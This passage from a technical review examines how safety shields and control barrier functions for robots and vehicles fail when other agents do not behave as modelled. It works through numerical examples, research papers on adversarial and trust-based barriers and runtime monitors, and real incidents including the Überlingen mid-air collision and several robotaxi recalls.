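Two vehicles are driving straight at each other, each at 10 m/s. Each can brake at 5 m/s², and they have 20 metres to spare. Their closing speed is 20 m/s, which equals the limit of √(2 × 10 × 20). They are therefore at the edge of the safe set, and both have to brake fully. Each then needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop, which is just enough.

If only the shielded vehicle brakes, the closing speed falls at 5 m/s² instead of 10. The vehicles collide after about 1.2 seconds, even though the shielded one did everything its certificate required. Their closing speed at impact is √(20² − 2 × 5 × 20), or about 14.1 m/s, with the shielded vehicle moving at 4.1 m/s and the other still at 10.

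The vehicles can collide even if the other driver is neither hostile nor careless. If the second vehicle brakes fully but starts half a second late, they collide at a closing speed of about 9.7 m/s. If it brakes at once but manages only 4 m/s² because the road is wet, 20% less than full braking, they collide at about 6.3 m/s, nearly a third of the original closing speed.

Cai and colleagues also define a barrier function for "non-cooperative" agents, but it covers only stationary obstacles because it sets the other agent's speed and acceleration to zero. Applied to the oncoming vehicle, it would treat that vehicle as parked and let the shielded one drive at up to 14.1 m/s with 20 metres to spare.

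Their experiment has the same limit. Two agents patrol a small square area with three fixed obstacles, and in every run either both have barrier functions or neither does, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one has them. With barrier functions, the average reward, which depends heavily on keeping a safe distance, was high from the start of training, while agents without them took about 3,200 episodes to converge.

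### Conditions for the worst case

The obvious remedy is to stop counting on the other agent. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, divide the agents into normal ones, which use the shield, and adversarial ones, which always take the action that does most to reduce safety. With the signs arranged as above, their condition is

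(parts due to the normal agents) + (worst possible parts due to the adversaries) ≥ −α · h + η.

The extra margin η allows for movement between measurements and for outside disturbances. A computer measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement, while everything keeps moving. The margin therefore grows with the time between measurements.

Under their first theorem, a system that is safe at one measurement stays safe until the next if the normal agents choose actions that meet this condition. This holds for anything the adversaries can physically do, because every other action reduces safety by no more than the worst one. A second theorem extends the result to agents that measure at different times, with each normal agent broadcasting its latest action for the others to include in their calculations.

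The proof requires the normal agents to know which agents are adversarial, and Usevitch and Panagou leave identifying them to other work. If a shield mistakes an adversary for a normal agent, it relies on a contribution that the adversary does not make, as in the head-on example. In the second version, the adversary could also broadcast one action and take another.

The theorems also require that an action meeting the condition exists. Usevitch and Panagou say that determining which starting positions ensure such an action continues to exist is an open problem. They give two simple counterexamples, in which adversaries surround a normal agent or pin it against an obstacle. A third theorem gives a sufficient condition, which is that everywhere near the edge of the safe set, the normal agents' strongest safe response outweighs the adversaries' strongest attack by more than a margin.

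Two simulations tested the method. In the first, three normal robots had to follow a moving formation around obstacles while two adversaries chased them. In the second, four normal agents moving in three dimensions faced four adversaries and ten obstacles. The normal agents stayed safe throughout both. When Usevitch and Panagou repeated the first simulation with η, the allowance for measurement gaps and disturbances, set to zero, the normal agents violated the safety limit for a time, so the allowance was necessary.

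These simulations favoured the normal agents, however. In the first, the adversaries had half the normal robots' top speed and half their turning rate. In the second, they had three quarters of the normal agents' top speed and maximum control input. Whenever no action met the condition, the normal agents applied their strongest safe response. The first two theorems do not cover those steps, so safety then depended on the agents' advantage in speed.

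#### Rules that combine several requirements

Some safety rules, such as "at least two of these three links must stay intact", are hard to express with a single number h. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the worst-case condition to such rules by replacing h with a symmetric matrix H. The system is safe when none of H's eigenvalues is negative. The condition now requires the smallest eigenvalue of dH/dt + cH to be at least δ, where c plays the role of α. The margin δ is proportional to the time between measurements, so measuring twice as often halves it.

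By the main theorem, the normal agents keep the system safe if they always choose actions that meet this condition. The hardest question is whether such an action exists in every relevant state, and the theorem doesn't prove that it does, because the definition of a valid H already requires it. The paper contains no simulations.

The matrix version also seems to weaken what "worst case" means, because two matrices, unlike two numbers, often cannot be ranked. If an adversary stands between two robots, moving closer to one takes it further from the other, so neither move is worse for both requirements. Usevitch defines the adversary's action as the one that minimises its contribution to H, but no such action exists in a case like this.

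The earlier argument that covering the worst action covers all others therefore doesn't apply here. A designer could instead find one response that satisfies the condition against every extreme action of the adversary. Because the condition is linear in the adversary's action, that response would also work against any mixture of those actions.

### The price of assuming the worst

In the head-on example, the distance a vehicle needs depends on what it assumes about the other vehicle. In the table, both vehicles start at 10 m/s and can't steer aside, and the shielded vehicle can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in either direction.

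| Assumption about the other vehicle | Distance needed | What the shielded vehicle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes at 5 m/s² | 20 m | Stop |
| It keeps driving at 10 m/s | 40 m | Stop, then reverse at up to 10 m/s |
| It accelerates at 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | Stop, then reverse at up to 30 m/s |
| It accelerates at 5 m/s² | No distance is enough | Nothing works |

The third row already requires something no ordinary car can do. In the last row, the vehicles are equally powerful, and the shielded one can never reduce the closing speed. It could escape by turning off the road, but then its safety depends on having somewhere to go.

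The worst-case assumption can also stop an agent when the others are not trying to collide with it. Suppose a robot sets its own speed, α is 1 per second, and every neighbour might approach at 2 m/s. Ignoring η, the robot may then approach a neighbour at no more than h − 2 m/s, where h is the spare distance in metres. With 5 metres to spare, it may approach at up to 3 m/s. With 2 metres, it may not approach at all. With 1 metre, it has to back away at at least 1 m/s, even if the neighbour is standing still.

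If a second neighbour is on the other side, also with 1 metre to spare, the robot must back away from both at once, so no action satisfies the condition. The certificate then no longer applies, even though nobody has done anything threatening. This is the continuous version of the corridor example in the first section, where allowing for everything orange might do left no safe starting point.

A larger α shrinks the zone in which the robot has to retreat. With α at 10 per second, the robot starts retreating at 0.2 metres instead of 2. But it may then approach much faster from the same distance, so it must be able to reverse direction almost instantly. The right value of α therefore depends on both the robot and how its neighbours behave.

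### Adjusting the margin to trust

*Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) lets each robot adjust α separately for each neighbour as it moves. In the paper's motivating example, a second robot is about to cross the first robot's path. The second robot is not hostile, but it puts its own task first. The first robot may turn away and leave its route if its α is fixed at a cautious value, but with a larger α it can slow down, let the other robot pass and continue.

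The robot does not need to know which neighbours are cooperative. It gives each one two scores between 0 and 1. The margin score ρ₁ is high if the neighbour's motion leaves plenty of room to satisfy the safety condition. The direction score ρ₂ is high if the neighbour appears to turn away from its own goal to make room. Trust is then

(ρ₁ − m) · ρ₂ if ρ₁ is at least m, and (ρ₁ − m) · (1 − ρ₂) otherwise,

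where m is the lowest satisfactory margin score. Suppose m is 0.5. A neighbour with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a trust of 0.32, so α rises and the robot may approach it faster. If the scores drop to 0.3 and 0.2, trust falls to −0.16 and α starts to fall.

Misplaced trust lets the robot approach a neighbour faster and get closer to it, but does not remove the limit at the edge of the safe set. However much the robot trusts the neighbour, it applies its safety condition to the worst motion it predicts for that neighbour. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so α · h is zero whatever the value of α. Parwana and colleagues use this to prove that the robot stays safe while α changes, as long as α changes smoothly.

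This proof covers a single constraint and assumes the robot's controls are unlimited. With ordinary brakes, misplaced trust can cause a crash. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and h is the distance to a stopped vehicle ahead. With α at 0.5, the car may drive at 10 m/s until it is 20 metres away, and it can then brake hard enough to keep satisfying the condition. If trust has raised α to 2, the car may keep driving at 10 m/s until it is 5 metres away, but it needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 7.1 m/s.

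Withdrawing trust also takes time. If α is 2 and distrust lowers it by 0.5 per second, α takes 3 seconds to return to 0.5. An adversary could exploit this delay by behaving well until α is high. It might not have to behave well, because the margin score tends to be high for any agent that is still far away.

The robot can also mistake a cooperative neighbour for an uncooperative one, for example when the neighbour swerves to avoid an attacker. The robot then keeps more distance from that neighbour than necessary.

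A second theorem is meant to show that the robot always has a permitted action when it has to satisfy several constraints, provided α does not fall too fast. The limit on how fast α may fall cannot be right as printed. Any constant α satisfies it, so a robot with a constant α would never run out of permitted actions before reaching the edge of the safe set. But Parwana and colleagues note that a robot surrounded by adversaries would have to keep raising α to have any permitted action, until a collision is unavoidable. The proof seems to go wrong by adding the possible changes in h as if they always helped, when a guarantee has to assume that they hurt.

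#### The simulated chase

In the simulation, one adversary chased one of three shielded robots while two other robots crossed the area, ignoring everyone else. The shielded robots didn't know which was which. They reached their goals on time and stayed close to their planned routes, while robots with a fixed α strayed from theirs and failed to arrive.

Trust in the adversary was positive at first, so the robot relaxed its margin towards the agent that was chasing it. It still avoided a collision. Parwana and colleagues explain that the starting value of α, 0.8, was already very cautious, which left room to relax it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that trust was needed, since a larger fixed α might have worked as well. The result is also uncertain because the printed value of m is 1, which the margin score can never reach, and trust could never have been positive with that setting.

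Safety in this simulation depended mainly on the assumed bound on the neighbours' motion. Under this bound, a neighbour's velocity changes by at most 10% of its current speed in each 0.05-second time step. A neighbour moving at 2 m/s could therefore accelerate at up to 4 m/s². The shield would treat a neighbour at rest as unable to start moving, because 10% of zero is zero. The bound held in the simulation because every robot's controller produced smooth motion, but a real adversary could break it by standing still and then moving suddenly.

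### Following an agent that nobody controls

In some tasks, a robot must keep a safe distance from a pedestrian or vehicle that it does not control, but also stay within range of it. The robot may not see that agent directly. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case.

Each controllable robot runs an observer, a program that estimates the positions of all the other agents from messages it exchanges with its neighbours. At least one controllable robot must be able to see each uncontrollable agent. The robot then calculates its own version of the barrier function from the estimates and subtracts a correction:

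ĥ = h(estimated state) − correction.

The robot compares ĥ with the true value of h and keeps adjusting the correction so that ĥ always stays below h, but by no more than a shrinking limit. If the estimates become too optimistic, the correction grows, ĥ falls, and the robot has to respond. Because ĥ is always below h, the real system stays safe as long as ĥ doesn't become negative. Peng and colleagues prove that one controllable robot can ensure this without any help from the uncontrollable agent.

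The robot must know the true value of h at every moment, even though it doesn't know the full state. Peng and colleagues argue that this requirement is reasonable for collision avoidance, where h depends only on a distance that a radio sensor can measure. The requirement is less plausible when h combines distances between agents that are far apart.

The proof assumes that every agent's control effort is bounded, but the optimisation that chooses a controllable robot's action doesn't include such a limit. The proof therefore doesn't show that a robot with limited speed can always respond strongly enough. The simulation did impose limits, with three controllable robots and one uncontrollable robot, all with a top speed of 0.22, moving among three obstacles. One of the controllable robots had to stay within a distance of 1.25 of the uncontrollable one, and all the safety requirements held throughout.

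In that test, the uncontrollable robot drove to a goal and was no faster than its follower. If it had driven straight away at 0.32 from its starting distance of about 0.51, the gap would have grown by at least 0.1 per second and passed 1.25 in less than 8 seconds. Better estimates from the observer would not have prevented this, because the follower could not have driven fast enough to keep up.

### Barrier functions learned from data

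All these methods need a valid h, and deriving one by hand becomes harder as the machines and rules become more complicated. A designer can instead train a neural network to serve as h. The training program samples many states and penalises the network if h is positive in an unsafe state, is negative in a state that should be safe, or falls too fast under the policy's action. A low penalty on the sampled states is evidence that the network is nearly right, but the theorem requires the condition to hold in every state of the safe set.

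One way to close this gap is to check a grid of states and require some margin at each point. If the designer knows how fast the condition can change between points, a large enough margin covers the states in between. But the grid soon becomes too large. Describing two cars on a flat surface takes at least six numbers, two for their relative position and four for their velocities. With 50 values for each number, the grid has about 16 billion states. A third car adds four more numbers, which raises the total to about 10¹⁷ states.

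Random sampling takes less computation but, as with the cut-ins counted earlier, it can only put an upper bound on how common violations are. Even if a million sampled states show no violation, about three in every million states could still violate the safety condition, and the learned policy may spend much of its time in those few states.

With several agents, how fast h falls also depends on how the others move. Suppose every vehicle in training runs the same controller and brakes at 5 m/s² when it has to. In every training run, both vehicles then stop in time from the head-on position with 20 metres to spare. The network can correctly learn that this position is safe under the training conditions, and a check against those conditions will confirm it. Against a driver who doesn't brake, the same position leads to the collision at 14.1 m/s. Adding more vehicles to the training would not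 reveal this, since they would all brake too.

The designer can train the network against the worst motion other agents are capable of, instead of the motion they showed in training. The network then has to learn the larger distances in the table above, and where no distance is enough, no valid function exists. A test can distinguish networks trained in these two ways only if some of the agents in it run a different controller.

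## Can a shield detect in operation that its model is wrong?

A shield whose model assumes that an oncoming driver will brake could at least check whether the driver is braking. The trust-based barrier functions in the last section do something similar, but they only adjust a margin and keep the same bound on what a neighbour can do. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* that existing shields usually treat their model as fixed and correct. If one of the model's assumptions fails, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

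The original hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues have a fail-safe mode, but it responds to errors by the controller, not to traffic that departs from the model. When the traffic-light controller makes an error, the shield may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps. If the controller makes a second error in that time, the shield stops trying to keep its changes small and only enforces the rules. Detecting that the traffic no longer behaves as the model assumes requires a separate component, called a monitor.

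### From an assumption to a monitor

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a way to generate monitors automatically. In its example, a robot has to drive through an aisle from an assembly area to a loading area. An obstacle stands in a parallel walkway, and the designer assumes that it never moves. The formula for this assumption is "always, if the obstacle is in the walkway now, it is in the walkway at the next step".

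A compiler turns each such formula into a constraint on two successive moments. At every step, the monitor gives a solver this constraint, along with the robot's action and the states before and after it. The solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they can't, the step has violated the assumption. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, the monitor reports a violation and the robot abandons its current action.

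A monitor can check any assumption about single moves in this way, including the corridor assumption that orange never enters a cell blue occupies. But it can only use what the sensors record. In the water-tank example, suppose the pump delivers 3 litres a second instead of the assumed maximum of 2. If 1 litre a second is flowing out, the tank gains 2 litres a second, which the model allows. A monitor that reads only the level will miss the fault until the outflow drops.

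Assumptions that something will eventually happen are harder still to check. If a car's progress depends on other drivers eventually letting it through, no finite wait proves that they never will. Georgescu and colleagues therefore issue only a warning when such an event is long overdue.

### Assumptions that one step cannot refute

If the model has a probability wrong, again no single step contradicts it. In the earlier corridor case, orange steps into blue's cell in 3% of encounters, not in 1% as blue's model assumes. Over a batch of 300 encounters, the model predicts an average of three such steps, but the real average is nine. If the model were right, a monitor that sounds an alarm at eight or more would give a false alarm in about 1% of batches. At the true rate of 3%, the same monitor would miss the error in about a third of batches.

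Other assumptions concern quantities that no sensor measures directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) replace the yes-or-no monitor for these assumptions with one that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They first prove a system safe under several assumptions, then build a monitor for each and combine the estimates. The simplest method is to multiply them, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

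One of their two case studies is a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. The first monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are in the range the proof covers. The second checks whether the last four observations fit the vehicle's equations of motion, which they may not if a fin has jammed. The product of the two monitors' outputs separated safe from unsafe outcomes with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separately, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66. In the other study, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill within a time limit. The product scored 0.78, and the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67.

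Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a bound that adds three terms:

average error of the stated confidence ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

Here e₁ is an upper limit on how often the system stays safe even though its behaviour lies outside the model. e₂ is the same limit for behaviour that the model includes but the assumptions exclude, and e₃ is the combined monitor's average error about the assumptions. If the terms are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, the stated confidence differs from the true probability of safety by at most 0.20 on average. The bound does not limit how likely a failure is, since an accurate monitor may report a 90% chance of a crash.

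A shield with generous margins often stays safe when an assumption is broken, so an alarm about the broken assumption is a poorer predictor of harm. In the case studies, violations were still fairly good predictors: 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's stayed safe despite a violation. Even so, in the worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

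### Repairing the shield after an alarm

Once a monitor has found a violation, the shield needs a model that allows what has just happened. Georgescu and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated mine, where a pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The shield's model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

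The method pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit the observed events. It then checks whether a shield can still enforce the original rules. If not, it looks for a slightly weaker set of rules that a shield can enforce. In the mine example, the pump now has to run when the water is high only if there is no methane.

With a static shield that let the agent's own action through whenever the rules conflicted, no evaluation run in the changed mine met the target rules. With the repaired shield, every run did, across ten separately trained agents. But the target rules were the repaired ones, so the perfect score means that the shield enforced rules that allow the mine to flood for as long as the methane lasts.

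In the corridor, if blue's shield drops the assumption that orange stays out of occupied cells, no safe starting point remains, and the only repair left is to weaken the rule against collisions. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired shield always covers the system's current state, but the proof depends on letting the procedure weaken the rules as far as necessary, in the extreme case to a rule that is always true.

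Meng and Kress-Gazit keep the safety rules and look for new abilities instead. When the obstacle blocks the aisle, their method proposes a new route through the walkway, and a motion planner computes how to drive it. They tested this on a real robot carrying a cup between tables. The robot recovered from three surprises in one run: a stone changed tables, the cup became empty on the way, and a cone moved into the robot's path. Relaxing the assumption took up to 0.5 seconds, finding new abilities took between 10.7 and 95 seconds, and computing the new strategy took up to 2.6 seconds.

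The relaxed assumption about an obstacle allows only the exact step that was observed, with everything else in the same place and the robot taking the same action. A cone that moved once is therefore still assumed to be fixed in every other situation. That may be enough if somebody kicked the cone, but a driver who habitually cuts in would set off a new alarm in each new situation.

### When an alarm comes too late

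Repair doesn't help if the system can no longer avoid a violation by the time the model error is detected. Meng and Kress-Gazit give the example of an obstacle that moves into the aisle while the robot is there. The corridor monitor can also detect the error too late, because if blue is standing still, orange's first forbidden step is the collision itself.

To state the condition generally, start a clock when the other agent first leaves the model. Detection time runs until the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm until the backup policy takes effect. Call a state recoverable if some action can still keep the system safe given what the other agent is really doing. The alarm can prevent harm only if

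detection time + reaction time < time to the last recoverable state.

The shield's own winning region can't supply the right-hand side, because it comes from the wrong model. In the earlier water-tank case, where a stronger pump raises the level from 93 litres to 102, the monitor sounds the alarm after one second, when the level is one litre above what the model allows. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, so the last recoverable state was the one before the valve opened. If the first faulty opening had come at 90 litres, the level would have peaked at 99, and a repaired shield could have prevented any later opening above 90.

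The same arithmetic applies to a second experiment by Georgescu and colleagues, which used the video game Seaquest. A submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step until 48 units remain, then two. The repaired shield never let the oxygen run out, though it dropped the goal of reaching divers at some depths. But the experiment didn't test a late alarm, because the submarine could still surface from anywhere when consumption doubled. In the model, rising from the greatest depth takes 23 steps, or 46 units at the doubled rate. If consumption had doubled at 30 units, the old shield could have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom with only 15 steps of oxygen left.

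#### A sudden swerve

Suppose a shielded car is driving at 30 m/s, and a car in the next lane, 14 metres ahead, is doing 20 m/s. The shield's model assumes that the other car never changes lanes, but that car swerves in front and keeps its speed. Braking at 5 m/s², the shielded car uses up 10 metres of the gap before it matches the other car's speed. The gap closes at 10 m/s until braking starts, so the shielded car must brake within 0.4 seconds, before the other 4 metres are gone, to avoid a collision.

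If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and waits for three readings to rule out a brief fluctuation, detection takes 0.3 seconds. The brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, so the total delay is 0.5 seconds and the cars collide at about 3.2 m/s. An alarm on the first reading would come early enough to prevent the collision, but this setting would also cause more false alarms. If the gap had been 10 metres or less, no monitor could have prevented the collision.

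Searching for new abilities takes too long to respond to a swerve, so the system must first switch to a backup policy computed in advance. It can then search for a repair only if it can wait safely. A factory robot can often do so by standing still, which an aircraft can't do in flight.

#### A slow drift in driving style

Suppose that over several months, drivers go from cutting in during 1% of encounters to 3%, but the shield's model still uses the old probability. Detecting the change within seconds matters much less here, because the designer has days to respond. The main concern is how much harm occurs while the monitor collects enough encounters to detect it.

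By the earlier calculation, 300 encounters at the new rate include nine cut-ins on average. If the shield fails on one cut-in in a thousand, the chance of a collision during those encounters is about 0.9%. If one cut-in in three ends in a collision, the monitor will have recorded about three collisions by the end of them. For drift, the last recoverable state is therefore the point at which the accumulated risk exceeds what the designer can tolerate. A self-adjusting margin, like that of adaptive conformal prediction, can follow a slow drift, but it widens only after the predictions have begun to miss.

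#### What a monitor can add

If an absolute certificate must guarantee that the alarm comes in time whenever a particular kind of swerve begins, the timing condition requires the car to always be in a state from which it can survive that swerve. A shield that included the swerve in its model from the start would also permit all those states, so the monitor gives the car no extra freedom.

A monitor can still detect behaviour that the designer never thought of, if that behaviour begins while there is room to respond. It can also make later encounters safer, including those of other vehicles that receive its warning. Some false assumptions will show up in logs before deployment, as a later section discusses.

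### Starting cautious and relaxing

The timing problem arises because the shield starts with an optimistic model and has to make it more cautious later. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with cautious bounds and relaxes them as measurements arrive. This requires no new proof because the original proof treats the bounds as parameters.

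One example is a train that must stop before a point e. The shield lets it accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / 2B ≤ e,

where x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time until the next decision. The left-hand side is the place where the train would stop if it accelerated for the whole of T and then braked, so the rule already allows for the delay before the next check. At 20 m/s, with A = 1 m/s² and T = 1 second, a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s² requires about 462 metres. If measurements show that the train can brake at 0.8 m/s² or more, about 296 metres are enough.

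Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues subtract that chance from a safety budget. With a budget of one in a million and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of error per update, the shield can make 100 updates, after which its bounds stay fixed. The system can become unsafe only if at least one bound is wrong, so it stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. The component that selects the measurements must not have access to their values, since it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones. Budgets also add up across runs. With a budget of one in ten million per trip, the total for a million trips is 10%.

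Feng and colleagues apply the method to another agent in a simulated encounter between two aircraft. The shield treats the intruder as hostile until observations show that it is following the rules of a collision-avoidance system. A gentler manoeuvre is then enough. The shielded agents never crashed, while unshielded ones crashed 987 times on average during training. The adaptive shield also earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with 4.5 when it could not update its bounds. If the evidence about the intruder arrives late, the only harm is that the aircraft turns more sharply than it needed to.

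This advantage depends on the unknown quantity staying constant. Bounds that hold for the whole run can only become tighter, and the guarantee no longer applies if the environment stops matching the model. Suppose the train measures a braking rate of 0.8 m/s² on dry rails, and rain then reduces the real rate to 0.6 m/s². The shield still permits acceleration at 296 metres, and the train overruns its stopping point by about 92 metres. An intruder could exploit the same weakness by following the rules until the shield classifies it as compliant and then breaking them.

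Feng and colleagues solve a related problem for a train on a track whose slope varies. Their bound on the slope loosens as the train moves away from where the slope was measured, at the fastest rate the slope can change. A designer could similarly loosen a bound on a driver's behaviour over time. This would cover a slow drift if its maximum speed were known, but not a sudden change of mind, which has no such limit.

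### Several agents that revise their models

The experiments described here did not test any of these four methods with several learning agents. Ruchkin and colleagues monitored one vehicle at a time, Meng and Kress-Gazit used one robot, and Georgescu and colleagues trained one agent in each changing environment. In Feng and colleagues' aircraft encounter, only one of the two aircraft learned.

A repair is harder when other shields rely on the rule it weakens. Suppose car 5 in the platoon detects that car 4 may run into it, and weakens its own promise about the distance to car 6. Car 6's certificate relied on the old promise, so it lapses as soon as car 5 adopts the new rule. Car 6's monitor won't report anything until car 5 does something the old promise ruled out, which may be too late. Car 5 would have to announce the repair before acting on it, and the designer would have to recompute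 the shields that depend on the old promise. Under a circular contract, the designer would have to check the whole team again.

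## Have safety systems in service failed because others did not behave as modelled?

The clearest case is the mid-air collision of two aircraft with matching collision-avoidance systems. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute almost second by second.

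### Coordinated advice in the air

Both aircraft had version 7 of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control. Each unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance, direction and height, and recalculates every second the time left until the closest approach. At cruising altitude, it alerts its crew to the other aircraft when 48 seconds remain. If the aircraft are still in conflict at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

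The two units coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends without their flight paths crossing. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew received "descend" and the Tupolev's crew received "climb". The decentralised shields of Melcer and colleagues are similar in that each agent's actions are safe only in combination with what the other agent's shield permits. But TCAS relies on the pilots to move the aircraft, and assumes that they will respond within 5 seconds and settle at a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

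The advisories came 36 seconds before the collision. By a rough calculation, if both crews had responded as assumed, each aircraft would have moved a little over 700 feet vertically, leaving more than 1,400 feet between them. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would have separated them by more than 700 feet. The system could therefore tolerate a crew that stayed level, but not one that moved opposite to its advisory.

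The Tupolev's crew descended against their TCAS advisory because a controller in Zurich had told them to descend. He noticed the conflict late and began giving the instruction 43 seconds before the collision. The crew were starting their descent when TCAS told them to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. He didn't know about either aircraft's TCAS advisory because no automatic link was in use to send advisories to the ground, and he didn't hear the Boeing's crew report their descent 13 seconds before the collision.

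The Boeing's TCAS unit issued an instruction to descend faster because the predicted separation was not growing. The crew complied, which made things worse by reducing the difference in height between the two aircraft. The Tupolev's unit issued an instruction to climb faster only 14 seconds later, because the two units don't coordinate these strengthened instructions.

#### Why the advice did not reverse

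Version 7 could reverse both advisories if a crew responded the wrong way, but only if four conditions held:

- The predicted separation at the closest approach had to be greater in the new direction, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least 9 seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

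BFU concluded that the aircraft did not meet the rule's conditions. The two timing conditions held for about 23 seconds, so the unmet condition must have been the one on height. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, and 8 seconds before the collision they were less than 100 feet apart in height. The rule could detect a wrong response only after it had clearly changed which aircraft was higher, which may never happen when both descend together. The designers made the conditions strict because frequent reversals would make pilots trust the system less.

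A later update, version 7.1, monitors whether crews are following their advisories and can reverse the advice when two aircraft keep converging vertically. At Überlingen, it could have changed the Boeing's advisory to a climb while the Tupolev continued down. Such a reversal also relies on the assumption that the other crew will stay on their current vertical path.

#### Why the crew followed the controller

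BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it and follow its advice. The rules did not ensure this. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described the controller's instructions, along with looking out of the window, as the most important means of avoiding a collision. International rules let pilots use their own judgement. The Tupolev's pilots had no simulator training with TCAS and, according to their airline, had never encountered an advisory in flight. BFU also listed the controller's late instruction, and the night staffing that left him working alone, among the causes.

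The advice would therefore have worked if both crews had followed it. The designers' most important assumption about the other aircraft was that its crew would comply, and they relied on manuals and training to ensure this.

The same thing may have happened again in June 2011. A press summary of a Swiss investigation, which Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, describes a near-collision close to Bern. One crew followed its advisories at first, then switched to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. This account is second-hand, so it is much weaker evidence than the BFU report.

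### When protective braking caused the collision

The road cases come mainly from recall reports that manufacturers file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis, a recall is often just public notice of a software update. Waymo (2024), for example, said it had begun installing its update about two months before it filed the recall. The companies write these reports themselves and have an interest in how they describe the fault.

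The road case closest to a shield involved the "reflexive planner", a safety feature in Cruise's robotaxis described in the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic as another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the safety feature braked hard. The other car went straight instead and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. McFarland (2022), in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

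A police report found the other driver most at fault, but speeding in the wrong lane is foreseeable behaviour. The other car had two plausible moves, and stopping protected the Cruise car against only one of them. A shield of the kind described in the first section would have had to find an action that was safe against both. There may have been no such action once the Cruise car was in the middle of the junction, in which case the shield would have had to block the turn earlier. Cruise described the event as a choice between two risks, and said the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

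Braking also relies on assumptions about the road user behind. In April 2024, a test vehicle operated by Zoox, another robotaxi company, was driving itself in San Francisco with a safety driver on board. A motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from one side of the lane to the other. Zoox later reported that its software had wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and that the motorcycle had hit the vehicle from behind. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle had braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake had hit the vehicle. NHTSA eventually counted four collisions to which Zoox vehicles had contributed. All involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

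In Brorholt and colleagues' platoon, each car's shield assumes that the car behind won't hit it. Here, the false alarms made that assumption less likely to hold, because a rider who sees no reason to brake won't expect the vehicle ahead to brake.

### When braking came too late

In three other recalls, the vehicle trusted a wrong prediction and responded too late, or not at all.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) concerns a collision in San Francisco in March 2023 between a driverless Cruise car and an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. The car's software first detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section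 with it, even though the rear section was in view and slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

Buses often slow down, so the vehicle didn't need to anticipate anything unusual here. Its software had information about the visible part of the bus but gave more weight to a model of the hidden part. A safety check that used only the distance to the rear section, and assumed that section might brake at any time, would not have depended on recognising that the bus was articulated.

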